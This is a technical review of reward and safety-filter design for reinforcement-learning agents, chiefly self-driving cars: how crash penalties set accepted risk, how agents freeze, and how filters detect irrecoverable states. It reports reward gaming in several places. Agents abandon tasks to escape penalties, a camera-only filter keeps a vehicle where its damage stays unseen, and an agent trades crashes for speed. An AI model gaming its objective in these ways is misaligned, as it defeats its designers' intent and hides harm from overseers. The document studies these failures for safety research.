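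Later work has kept the stepwise baseline for some purposes and proposed other reference points. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalizing one action repeatedly and never penalizes inaction. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) divides a joint penalty among several agents. Each agent's blame depends on how far the actual penalty exceeds the lowest one it could have achieved, so an agent receives a smaller penalty for damage it could not have reduced. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal in which the reference is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human, which for a car is a more useful comparison than letting go of the controls.

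### A sweep over penalty and discount

Even with a good baseline, the designer still has to choose the weight of the penalty. SafeLife is a set of grid tasks in which an agent moves among living patterns that it can easily destroy. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on these tasks with a range of weights for the side-effect penalty.

When the task was to remove certain patterns, small penalty weights had little effect on reward or side effects. At a weight of about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell almost to zero because the agents gave up the task. No weight gave a good compromise, since performance fell before safety improved. When the task was to create patterns, the agents could achieve a fairly high reward or few side effects, but not both. Every agent in that sweep had a negative combined score,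 which is worse than doing nothing.

*RLVP* (2026) isolates the extreme case, which it calls the inaction trap. With a penalty and no reward for the outcome, task success fell to zero for every random seed. The paper advises designers to keep the outcome reward as the main learning signal, and to penalise harmful actions but never the failure to act. Driving needs an exception to the rule against penalising inaction, because failing to brake can be as harmful as accelerating.

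The SafeLife sweep varied both the penalty and the discount factor in a navigation task. The penalty affected the overall score much more than the discount factor, which had only a weak effect. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but the side effects remained substantial at every setting. The agents could walk through green patterns, which collapse or spread chaotically when disturbed, or through yellow ones, which new random growth soon restores. None reliably learned to choose the yellow region.

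## How much risk does a given collision penalty accept?

In a deterministic system, a large enough penalty rules out every avoidable failure. On a real road, every trip carries some risk, so a car that drives for long enough will eventually crash. The penalty then determines how much progress offsets one crash. A designer can calculate this tradeoff before training by finding the crash rate above which staying parked would give a higher return.

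### The indifference point

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, which Bradley Knox and colleagues first posted in 2021 and published in 2023, sets out eight checks for reward functions. One of them measures accepted risk by comparing three trips. The car reaches its destination, or drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. Call the undiscounted returns of these trips $G_{succ}$, $G_{crash}$ and $G_{idle}$. If parking ranks between the other two, there is a probability of success $p$ at which driving and parking are worth the same:

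$$G_{idle} = p\,G_{succ} + (1-p)\,G_{crash}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G_{idle}-G_{crash}}{G_{succ}-G_{crash}}.$$

This is the *indifference point*. At that probability there are $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip. For a trip of length $L$, the distance per crash is therefore

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L.$$

Suppose a completed 10 km trip is worth 100 points, staying parked 0, and a crash halfway −50. Then $p$ is 50/150, or one third, which means one successful trip for every two crashes. The car covers 10 km on the successful trip and 5 km on each trip that ends in a crash, so it crashes twice in 20 km, or once per 10 km. Under this reward, any car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying parked. To move the break-even to one crash per million kilometres, the designer has to lower the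 value of the crash trip from −50 to about −10 million.

The arithmetic is simpler if the car earns its reward evenly along the route. The −50 is then 50 points for the first 5 km minus a penalty of 100, and the break-even distance is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in the harder traffic of San Francisco. At 10 points per kilometre, the penalties that break even at these distances are 8 million and 248,000.

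If driving safely doesn't reduce the car's other rewards, even a small penalty makes it optimal, so the indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. It matters when the car has to give up reward to drive safely. With a penalty of 100, saving one point's worth of time justifies an extra 1 per cent chance of a crash, and with a penalty of 8 million it justifies an extra chance of one in 8 million.

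### Seven of nine reward functions put a crash above parking

Knox and colleagues applied their checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They could calculate the three returns for nine of the ten, but in the remaining task a collision appeared impossible.

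In seven of the nine, crashing halfway earns more than staying parked, so no crash rate is high enough to make parking the better choice. This is usually because small rewards for speed or distance add up over a drive, while the crash penalty is fixed and applies only once. One method from 2018 deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian but adds the car's speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h earns 18,000 points. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

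The other two reward functions rank the trips correctly but accept a great deal of risk. The first, for crossing an intersection, gives 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per time step. Its break-even is one crash per 0.11 km. The second, for a method called LeTS-Drive, deducts $1000(v^2+0.5)$ points for a collision at $v$ metres per second, and its break-even is one crash per 1.02 km. (The article prints a crash return of −515.71, which leaves out the speed term. The correct value is about −2,342, and the printed break-even agrees with it.)

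For comparison, the article uses police-reported crash rates for American drivers by age, which are highest per kilometre for sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds. It estimates the rate for a drunk driver of that age by multiplying theirs by 37, another study's estimate of the added risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 per cent or more. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions, LeTS-Drive's, allows a car to crash 2,000 times as often as such a driver.

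These figures depend on assumptions about speed, route length and time limits. The LeTS-Drive calculation, for example, assumes a parked car loses 0.1 points per step for up to 120 seconds. With a 240-second limit, parking would lose more points and the break-even would fall from 1.02 to 0.42 km per crash. The human rates also leave out collisions not reported to the police, whereas a simulator registers every contact. Neither problem is likely to account for a factor of 2,000.

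The way researchers choose their weights helps explain the result. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. This procedure finds a weight that suits a particular algorithm and amount of training, but it doesn't require researchers to decide how many crashes the finished car should be allowed.

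### The car that refuses to move

The main objection to stricter penalties is that the agent may learn not to drive. In the 10 km example, suppose a beginner crashes on half of its trips. If a crash trip is worth −10 million points, driving averages about −5 million per trip, while parking scores zero. Parking is the right choice for an agent this unsafe, but a parked car gathers no driving experience, so the agent never becomes safe enough to drive.

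Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or use temporary shaping, raising the collision weight to its true value as the agent improves. They add that a fixed lenient weight works only while the agent drives poorly, because a weight low enough for a poor driver to keep driving is far too low for a good one.

The indifference point limits how fast the weight can rise. If the agent crashes on a fraction $q$ of its trips, driving scores higher on average than parking only while a crash trip loses fewer than $100(1-q)/q$ points. This limit is 100 points for an agent that crashes on every second trip, 9,900 for one that crashes on every hundredth, and about 10 million for one that crashes on one trip in 100,000. The schedule can therefore reach its true weight only if the agent becomes as safe as that weight requires, and otherwise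 parking is the right policy.

Knox and colleagues leave testing this idea experimentally to later work. Learning about such rare crashes takes an enormous amount of driving, which simulators can now provide. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a system called GigaFlow covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training. At one crash per million kilometres, that would include about 1,600 crashes.

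Cornelisse and colleagues describe how freezing arises in practice. Their simulated cars can continue after a collision and receive a penalty each time. A car that acts at random hits something far more often than it reaches its goal, so the value estimates become too pessimistic and the algorithm makes acceleration less likely. Some cars then learn to stay still. One remedy is to encourage enough random exploration early in training for the cars to reach their goals. Another is to remove a car when it crashes, without any penalty, so it loses only the chance of reaching its goal. This prevents the pessimism, but a crashed car and a parked car now both score zero, so any chance of reaching the goal makes driving worthwhile.

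Ending the episode at a collision can also lead to more collisions. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a robot arm has to reach a target among pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without an extra penalty for approaching obstacles reached a 100 per cent collision rate. One possible reason is that the reward deducts points for distance and time at every step, so an early collision stops the deductions. The researchers instead let the episode continue and deducted 0.2 points for each step the arm spent inside a pillar.

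Freezing can have causes other than a large collision penalty. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) retrained an earlier system whose reward combines speed, position and heading. With larger batches of data for each update, the car stopped driving on many routes, because a stationary car still earns a high reward for position and heading. Its driving score fell from 34 to 2. The paper also points out that if the reward contains only penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and other traffic reacts to the car, standing still is optimal however small the penalties are.

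### Reward functions since 2024

Jaeger and colleagues propose a simpler reward. The car earns up to 100 points for completing its route, and a collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point. They keep this penalty small so that the agent does not lose by starting to drive. The car earns 49 points if it crashes halfway and 0 if it stays parked, so the reward fails the same test as the seven older ones. A crash does forfeit the points for the rest of the route, and a complete trip without violations still earns the highest possible return. But the loss from a crash shrinks as the car advances. Without discounting, the loss is 101 points at the start, 51 halfway and only 2 when 1 per cent of the route remains.

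Other recent rewards do rank a crash below parking, but not by much. Cornelisse and colleagues give 1 point for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 100 and −50, the same values as the 10 km example. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The table shows what share of trips could end in a crash before parking became the better choice. It counts only these main terms, so the smaller rewards for speed, progress or smoothness would shift the figures.

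| Reward function | Success | Crash | Break-even share of trips with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, crash halfway | 100 | 49 | no limit |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, goal not reached | 1 | −0.75 | 57% |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning*, pedestrian | 25 | −15 | 63% |
| One crash per million km, on 10 km trips | 100 | −10 million | 0.001% |

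In the second row, the favourable case, a car that collides once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25 points, more than it would get for staying put. The fourth reward has another weakness, since it also deducts 15 points for leaving the road. These terms give the car no reason to swerve off the road to spare a pedestrian, and they deduct 5 fewer points for hitting another vehicle than for swerving off the road.

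Some designers choose much larger penalties. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a collision reward such as −3,000. How strict this is depends on the other rewards. An agent earning 10 points per kilometre would break even at one crash per 300 km. Penalties for standing still raise the crash risk an agent will accept, because they lower the value of parking. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets a penalty of 3.5 points for unnecessary idling and a base penalty of 5 for a collision.

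These examples are not a systematic sample, but they show no clear improvement in the exchange rate. Researchers have mostly changed other parts of the method. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) adds graded penalties for risky positions and speeds, so the agent gets a warning before it crashes. Other researchers vary the weights during training and give them to the agent as an input. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, confirm that this produces the intended range of driving styles. A designer can choose the exchange rate after training, but only within the range the agent trained on.

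Trained cars can be much safer than their rewards require. The agents of Cornelisse and colleagues had a break-even collision rate of 57 per cent, but they collided at a rate of 0.44 per cent in unseen nine-second scenarios. That is still about one crash every 30 minutes, or one per 20 km at an average of 40 km/h. Low collision rates may also depend on familiar traffic. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, cars trained against copies of themselves almost never caused collisions with those copies, but did not generalise to traffic that followed a standard rule-based model.

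In other cases, the agent's behaviour shows the exchange rate directly. *BXRL* (2026) follows an agent as it learns to drive on a simulated highway. It first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. With more training, it drove faster and crashed more often. This correctly optimised its reward, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the additional penalties.

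A designer who wants to set the rate deliberately has little official guidance. Abouelazm and colleagues found that existing standards for vehicle safety do not define safety in a form that a reward function can use. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. For deaths, designers could use existing government figures, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of a statistical life, $11.6 million, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each kilometre of travel brought a net benefit of one dollar, the break-even rate would be one death per 11.6 million kilometres, before counting injuries or damage.

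## Why can irrecoverability not be read off an observation?

To apply a penalty at the point of no return, the designer needs a rule that recognises irrecoverable states. The rule usually has to work from an observation, the output of the agent's sensors, which may leave out the car's speed or the grip of the road. Records of past driving aren't enough to identify these states, because they contain only the actions somebody took, and irrecoverability depends on every possible action. The designer also seldom knows the dynamics well enough to work out what the other actions would have done.

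### One image, several states

Suppose a camera frame shows an obstacle 20 metres ahead of a car that can brake but not swerve. On a dry road, the car stops in 6 metres from 10 m/s but needs 39 metres from 25 m/s. The frame can look the same in both cases, although the first state is viable and the second is irrecoverable. Adding a speedometer reading is still not enough to tell whether the car can stop in time, because stopping distance also depends on the road surface. At 15 m/s, the car needs 14 metres on a dry road but about 75 metres on ice, where it can brake at only 1.5 m/s².

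States that produce the same observation are *aliased*. A penalty $p(o)$ computed from the frame $o$ has the same value in all aliased states. If $p(o)$ is positive, it penalizes the slow car for a danger it is not in, and if it is zero, the fast car enters an irrecoverable state unpenalized. An intermediate penalty does not help. If a fifth of such frames come from irrecoverable states, the designer might apply a fifth of a 100-point penalty. Both cars then lose 20 points at this distance, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to arrive at 10 m/s rather than 25.

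A policy that acts on the frame has the same limitation. *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (2017) therefore defines safety only for strategies that behave identically in states the agent cannot tell apart. Under this restriction, an agent may be unable to guarantee survival even from a viable state. Suppose a lorry blocks one of two lanes in fog, and a car is too close to stop, but its driver cannot see which lane is free. Both possible states are viable because steering into the free lane avoids the crash, but no single action works in both.

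Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove the general statement for safety filters that work on a learned representation in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. A neural network called an encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent*. If two states have the same latent and an action is safe in only one of them, every filter computed from the latent and the action is wrong in at least one. The proof separates two causes of this error. The encoder may have dropped information that a better encoder could keep, or the sensors may never have recorded it, in which case no encoder can restore it.

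Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the *overlap* as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions to accept none of the recorded unsafe ones. For example, if a cell holds 90 safe transitions and one unsafe one, the filter must refuse all 91.

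Their test is a simulated maze in which a ball must avoid the walls and a block. The ball's position and speed are always known, but the block appears only in the camera images. The researchers compared three encoders and set each filter's threshold to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

| Encoder | Overlap | Unsafe actions accepted | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Safe actions refused |
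|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict the next latent, for planning | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The same, with safety labels added to its training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder, trained on safety labels alone | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planning encoder had discarded information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter never distinguished the safe scene from the unsafe one. It still met the 2 per cent target because most unsafe actions involved walls. A filter can meet an average target while missing one kind of danger far more often than the average.

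Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a contact. The filter on the separate encoder kept the success rate at 72 per cent and cut contacts to 7 per cent. The filter on the planning encoder cut contacts to 4 per cent, but the planner reached only 39 per cent of the reachable goals. These results come from one maze and one planning model.

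### What a recorded crash proves

A state is irrecoverable only if every policy fails from it, but a recorded crash shows only that one policy failed. With three possible actions at each of the ten steps before impact, there are 59,049 action sequences, and the record rules out only one of them as a way to recover.

Labelling a fixed period before every crash as irrecoverable can mislabel many states. Suppose a designer marks the last two seconds, and a driver hits an obstacle at 15 m/s without braking. The marked stretch is 30 metres long, but on a dry road the driver could still have stopped by braking 14 metres before the obstacle, so more than half of the marked states were viable. On ice, the collision would have become unavoidable five seconds before impact, so the same rule would miss the first three seconds of the irrecoverable period.

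If a car comes to rest without hitting anything, every state on the way was viable, at least in a deterministic system. But the record does not show how close the car came to being unable to stop in time. A car that brakes from 25 m/s at 40 metres from a wall stops with a metre to spare, and its run gets the same label as that of a car that began braking at 100 metres. Likewise, if a car passes a pedestrian who happens to stand still, the record does not show whether the car could have stopped if the pedestrian had moved.

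Some tests label collisions as unavoidable by a rule that does not depend on the driving model under test. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts objects into the model's path and labels a collision unavoidable if no constant deceleration of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path prevents it within four seconds. With a look-ahead of half a second, this label applied to 22 per cent of the samples in one data set and 28 per cent in another. At longer look-aheads it applied to none. The rule considers only braking, so a swerve might have avoided some of these collisions.

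In the maze, too, "unsafe" means that the ball touches something during the action or the braking that follows, even if steering could have prevented the contact. This label suits a filter whose only backup is the brake. But if a penalty for entering irrecoverable states used it, the agent would also be penalized in states from which it could still steer clear.

Estimates of future failure have the same ambiguity. In *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a learned safety critic predicts whether a robot arm will collide under its ordinary controller. If its estimate exceeds 0.8, a separate avoidance policy takes over. The handover makes sense only because a high estimate does not mean that every policy would fail.

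### Labelling the failure and computing the rest

A designer who can label only the failure itself has to compute which states lead to it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) do this for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as an equation, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

Their *latent safety filter* starts with a *world model*, a neural network trained on recorded images and actions to predict the next latent. People label the images that show a failure, and a classifier $\ell(z)$ learns to give their latents negative values. The filter then solves the same recursion as Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, with $\ell(z)$ in place of the distance to the failure set and the world model in place of known dynamics. The resulting value $V(z)$ is negative if, according to the world model, failure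 is unavoidable. At run time, the filter computes the value of the latent that would follow the proposed action. If the value is below a small threshold, a learned safety policy takes over.

In one simulated task, a robot arm must lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In a recorded failure, the classifier reacted only at step 28, after the neighbouring blocks had fallen. The value $V$ was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip, although nobody had labelled that moment. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 per cent and raised safe completions from 64 to 80 per cent.

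Nakamura and colleagues compared the latent filter with SQRL, which uses the same world model but estimates a probability of failure. With a risk threshold of 0.1, SQRL failed in 28 per cent of trials. Halving the threshold reduced this to 22 per cent but left 70 per cent of trials unfinished. On a real arm, the latent filter corrected a policy that had been deliberately trained to lift the bag badly. Spills fell from 11 to 4 in 15 lifts, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out.

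In such a computation, "every action" covers only the actions that the world model can predict correctly. When the training data for a simulated car contained only straight driving and left turns, the filter classed states as lost if a right turn was the only way out. The filter can also miss real failures. After training on one brand of sweets, it still worked when the bag had a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer material. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised that the bags looked similar, but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

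*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user define a new failure at run time by providing an image of it, which makes the failure label easier to supply. The filter still depends on the world model to find the states that lead to that failure.

A world model can also predict a safe outcome for a danger missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into an unfamiliar forbidden area and the model predicts images of it jumping to a safe place. Seo and colleagues train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as another kind of failure. They tested this on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block from a stack, with 1,000 starting positions. Failures fell from 41 per cent without a filter to 30 per cent with a plain latent filter and 20 per cent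 with the disagreement rule. The share of unfinished trials rose from 1 to 8 per cent.

### When the sensors miss the decisive quantity

More training data cannot help if the sensors never record what determines the outcome. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this case in two experiments with a real robot arm.

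In the first, the arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. An ordinary camera shows melting but not temperature. In 20 trials, a filter that also had an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. The filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85 per cent of the trials, although its world model kept a memory of earlier frames.

In a simulated version, a vehicle starts on a hot area, and its camera image shows burn marks only after it leaves. The camera-only filter learned to keep the vehicle on the hot area, where it overheated without any visible sign. Labeling failures by what the camera shows can therefore also let an agent avoid the label by keeping the damage out of view.

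In the second experiment, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill only once it happens. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model put the probability of a spill below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, this happened only once.

High accuracy can hide such gaps. A classifier using the camera image was right about the wax 87 per cent of the time, largely because most frames were safe. Kim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. They estimate that the camera image removed 22 per cent and the infrared image 80 per cent.

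One remedy is to use the missing information only in training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received camera images but had to predict infrared images too. Using only the ordinary camera, its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it usually acted earlier than the filter with infrared input, and at more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan helps but could not detect how close the wax was to overheating.

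When training in a simulator, the designer can compute penalties from the simulator's true state. This removes aliasing from the reward, though the deployed policy still has to act on observations. Lee and colleagues use simulated scenes to train a network that estimates which space is occupied. On the real robot, the network still marks the table as an obstacle when the arm hides it from the camera, because the table was visible earlier. The researchers exclude deep cavities and complex hidden shapes, which a fixed camera cannot capture.

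Another remedy is to lower the risk threshold until the filter catches enough failures. For the rice bottle, Kim and colleagues aimed to let through about 12 per cent of the action sequences that cause a spill, which required a threshold of 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. With each model, the robot then spilled in 14 per cent of 50 trials with a full bottle. The camera-only filter kept spills this low by treating most empty bottles as full, so when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the robot completed the motion in only 18 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent with touch.

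### Histories of frames

In the first example, a second frame reveals the car's speed. If the obstacle is 19 metres away a tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and if it is 17.5 metres away, at 25 m/s. But a coasting car produces the same images on a dry road as on ice. So does a car that brakes gently, at 1 m/s², because both surfaces have enough grip for that. Only harder braking reveals the ice, and at 15 m/s it is too late to try this 20 metres from the obstacle, because the car needs at least 75 metres to stop on ice.

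Cao and Bansal (2026) study such a hidden change in *When World Models Lie*. A simulated car enters a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. Existing latent filters intervened too late, and the car crashed. Seo and colleagues' disagreement rule did not help, because the predictors all made the same wrong prediction. Disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar situation, but here the images looked familiar and only the dynamics had changed.

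Their own filter measures the error between each predicted latent and the one inferred from the next observation. It then finds the lowest safety value within some distance of the new prediction, and this distance grows with recent errors. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once, and the car turned away in time.

Cao and Bansal also ran 480 tests on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failed throws as theirs. The disagreement rule did better in a simulated task where the arm had to avoid toppling a vase. It had the fewest failures there under changed conditions, but it often brought the arm to a standstill.

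The paper describes its method as reactive and without a formal safety guarantee. The method becomes more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong, which is too late if the first error occurs after recovery has become impossible.

### Beliefs and hidden road users

An agent can also keep a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each state consistent with its observations so far. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 20 metres from an obstacle, and its belief puts the chance of ice at 5 per cent. If it brakes now, it will stop in time unless there is ice, so its chance of a collision is 5 per cent. A designer who accepts at most 1 per cent would have had to slow the car to 7.7 m/s by this point, so that it could stop even on ice. Recoverability is then measured by the agent's probability of survival given what it knows, which a single new observation can change.

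Belief-based planners can be less cautious than worst-case methods. But according to *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021), they provide no safety guarantee and need a simplified set of states to be computable. Many planners instead assume that a "phantom" road user is hidden behind every obstruction.

The car's earlier observations can narrow down these phantoms. If the car saw an empty gap between two vans one second ago, a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s can be at most 1.6 metres into it now. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) uses the observation history in this way to rule out impossible hidden vehicles. It also accounts for the car's response when it rates the danger of a hidden vehicle, so an avoidable conflict does not count as a certain crash. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*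 (2026) adds a set of possible hidden road users to its planner's state.

Some guarantees instead make obstacles partly responsible for avoiding collisions. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves a form of safety for robots with limited sensor coverage, provided that obstacles outside the visible area avoid the robot until it can detect them. On a street, a child hidden behind a van would have to avoid the car.

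Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, calculate what it costs to take on that responsibility. A car can stop before a point $\Delta s$ metres ahead, where a pedestrian may emerge, if its speed stays below

$$v_{sup} = \sqrt{t_R^2 a^2 + 2a\,\Delta s} \;-\; t_R\, a ,$$

where $t_R$ is its reaction time and $a$ its deceleration. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s², the limit is 6.6 m/s at 10 metres and 1.8 m/s at 2 metres. It applies as long as the pedestrian could reach the lane before the car has passed.

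In the simulation, a car drives down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and passes three large parked vehicles at a distance of 32.5 centimetres.

| Assumptions | Lowest speed limit | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden pedestrians | none | 16.8 s |
| Pedestrian at 1.6 m/s, reaction time 1 s, deceleration 6.5 m/s² | 0.46 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extreme values for all three | 0.0064 m/s | 76.0 s |

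The lowest limit in the last row is about 23 metres per hour. Yet the assumptions in the middle row do not cover every case, because a person can run at more than 10 m/s and a car may brake at less than 1 m/s² in winter. If a designer used either set of assumptions to label irrecoverable states, a car passing these parked vehicles at walking pace would incur the penalty, since even the middle row's limit falls to 0.46 m/s. Assumptions mild enough to allow walking pace would leave more collisions that the car cannot prevent. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone which collisions to accept as unavoidable, and call for a public debate.

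## How can an agent learn which states are beyond recovery?

Labelling irrecoverable states by rule requires assumptions about the road, the brakes and other people. An agent can instead learn from experience which states are irrecoverable. In most methods, the designer only has to recognise the failure itself, and the agent learns which states lead to it. Some methods estimate how likely a failure is, some predict what will happen next, and others estimate whether the agent can get back to where it was.

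### Estimating the risk of failure

A safety critic estimates how likely a failure is after a given action. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one with the recursion

$$Q_{risk}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{risk}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{risk}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if $s_t$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 1 in a failure state. Anywhere else, it is the expected estimate one step later, multiplied by a separate discount factor $\gamma_{risk}$. With $\gamma_{risk} = 1$, it is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller value, distant failures count for less. At 0.6, a certain crash four steps away has an estimate of 0.13, the same as a 22 per cent chance of a crash at the next step.

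Recovery RL uses the critic to switch between two policies. The task policy learns only from the task reward, while the recovery policy learns to lower the critic's risk estimate. Before the robot carries out a proposed action, the critic estimates the action's risk. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task reward therefore needs no failure penalty.

The task policy still has to learn from these interventions. If it proposes accelerating and the recovery policy brakes instead, Recovery RL records the result as if accelerating had slowed the car, so the task policy learns that proposing to accelerate gains nothing. When the researchers recorded the action actually taken, the robot rarely completed its task.

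The critic needs examples of failure before the agent starts learning its task, so the researchers collected some first. They steered the agent towards the nearest obstacle, or guided a simulated gripper towards a block, adding enough noise to make toppling likely. They used 20,000 recorded steps in the block task, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Skipping this preparation hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy afterwards.

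Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a real surgical robot arm that had to reach a target without touching obstacles. They scored each method by adding 1 to its number of successes and to its number of failures, then dividing the first by the second. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the real arm, where each method had three runs. Successes can make up for failures in this ratio, so an agent with 100 successes and one failure scores 50.5, while one with 10 successes and no failures scores only 11. If the failure is irreversible, the agent that never failed may be the better choice.

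In most tasks, the critic had already detected the danger and the recovery policy was in control when a failure happened. Either the state was already irrecoverable or a better recovery policy could have saved the robot. The critic's output does not distinguish between these cases because it evaluates only the current policies.

### Looking ahead in a learned model

Thomas and colleagues look for failures in simulated futures. For their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), the designer must supply a function that classifies any given state as a failure or not. The agent learns the dynamics itself.

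SMBPO first collects data with random actions and trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state and reward. It then starts many short simulated runs, or rollouts, from states the agent has visited. Each rollout lasts up to 10 steps, and a randomly chosen network predicts each step. If a rollout reaches a failure state, that state receives the penalised value. The policy learns from batches of 10 per cent real and 90 per cent predicted experience. An agent driving a car can therefore learn that accelerating towards a pedestrian leads to a collision without causing one, provided the networks predict the collision correctly.

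The algorithm uses the bound for deterministic systems to set the penalty, and recalculates it after every episode from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. Suppose a robot has earned between −1 and 1 point per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10 steps to failure, the equivalent one-off penalty is 121 points. If the robot later learns to run and earns up to 5 points per step, the penalty rises to 163.

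Rollouts of 10 steps worked slightly better than rollouts of 5. Ideally, a rollout is at least as long as the time to failure, but longer rollouts accumulate more prediction error. A controller that acts ten times a second covers only one second in 10 steps, much less than a car needs to stop at motorway speed. The agent could learn about a more distant collision only if it had also visited states closer to the crash, whose lower values could then spread back to earlier states.

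The safety guarantee applies to a more pessimistic algorithm than the one in the experiments. In the theory, the model predicts a set of possible next states $\widehat{T}(s,a)$ that always contains the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them:

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \widehat{T}(s,a)} \max_{a'} \underline{Q}(s',a').$$

The pessimistic values never exceed the true ones. If the penalty is large enough, every unsafe action has a true value below $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, so any action whose pessimistic value reaches this level must be safe. In an unfamiliar state, however, the set may have to be so large that no action's pessimistic value reaches this level.

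In practice, SMBPO averages the networks' predictions instead of using the worst one, because Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better and suspected that using the worst case hindered exploration. The two rules can lead to different actions. Suppose four networks predict that an action is worth 50 points and a fifth predicts a crash worth −100. The average is 20, so the agent prefers this action to a safe one worth 10, whereas under the worst-case rule it would choose the safe one.

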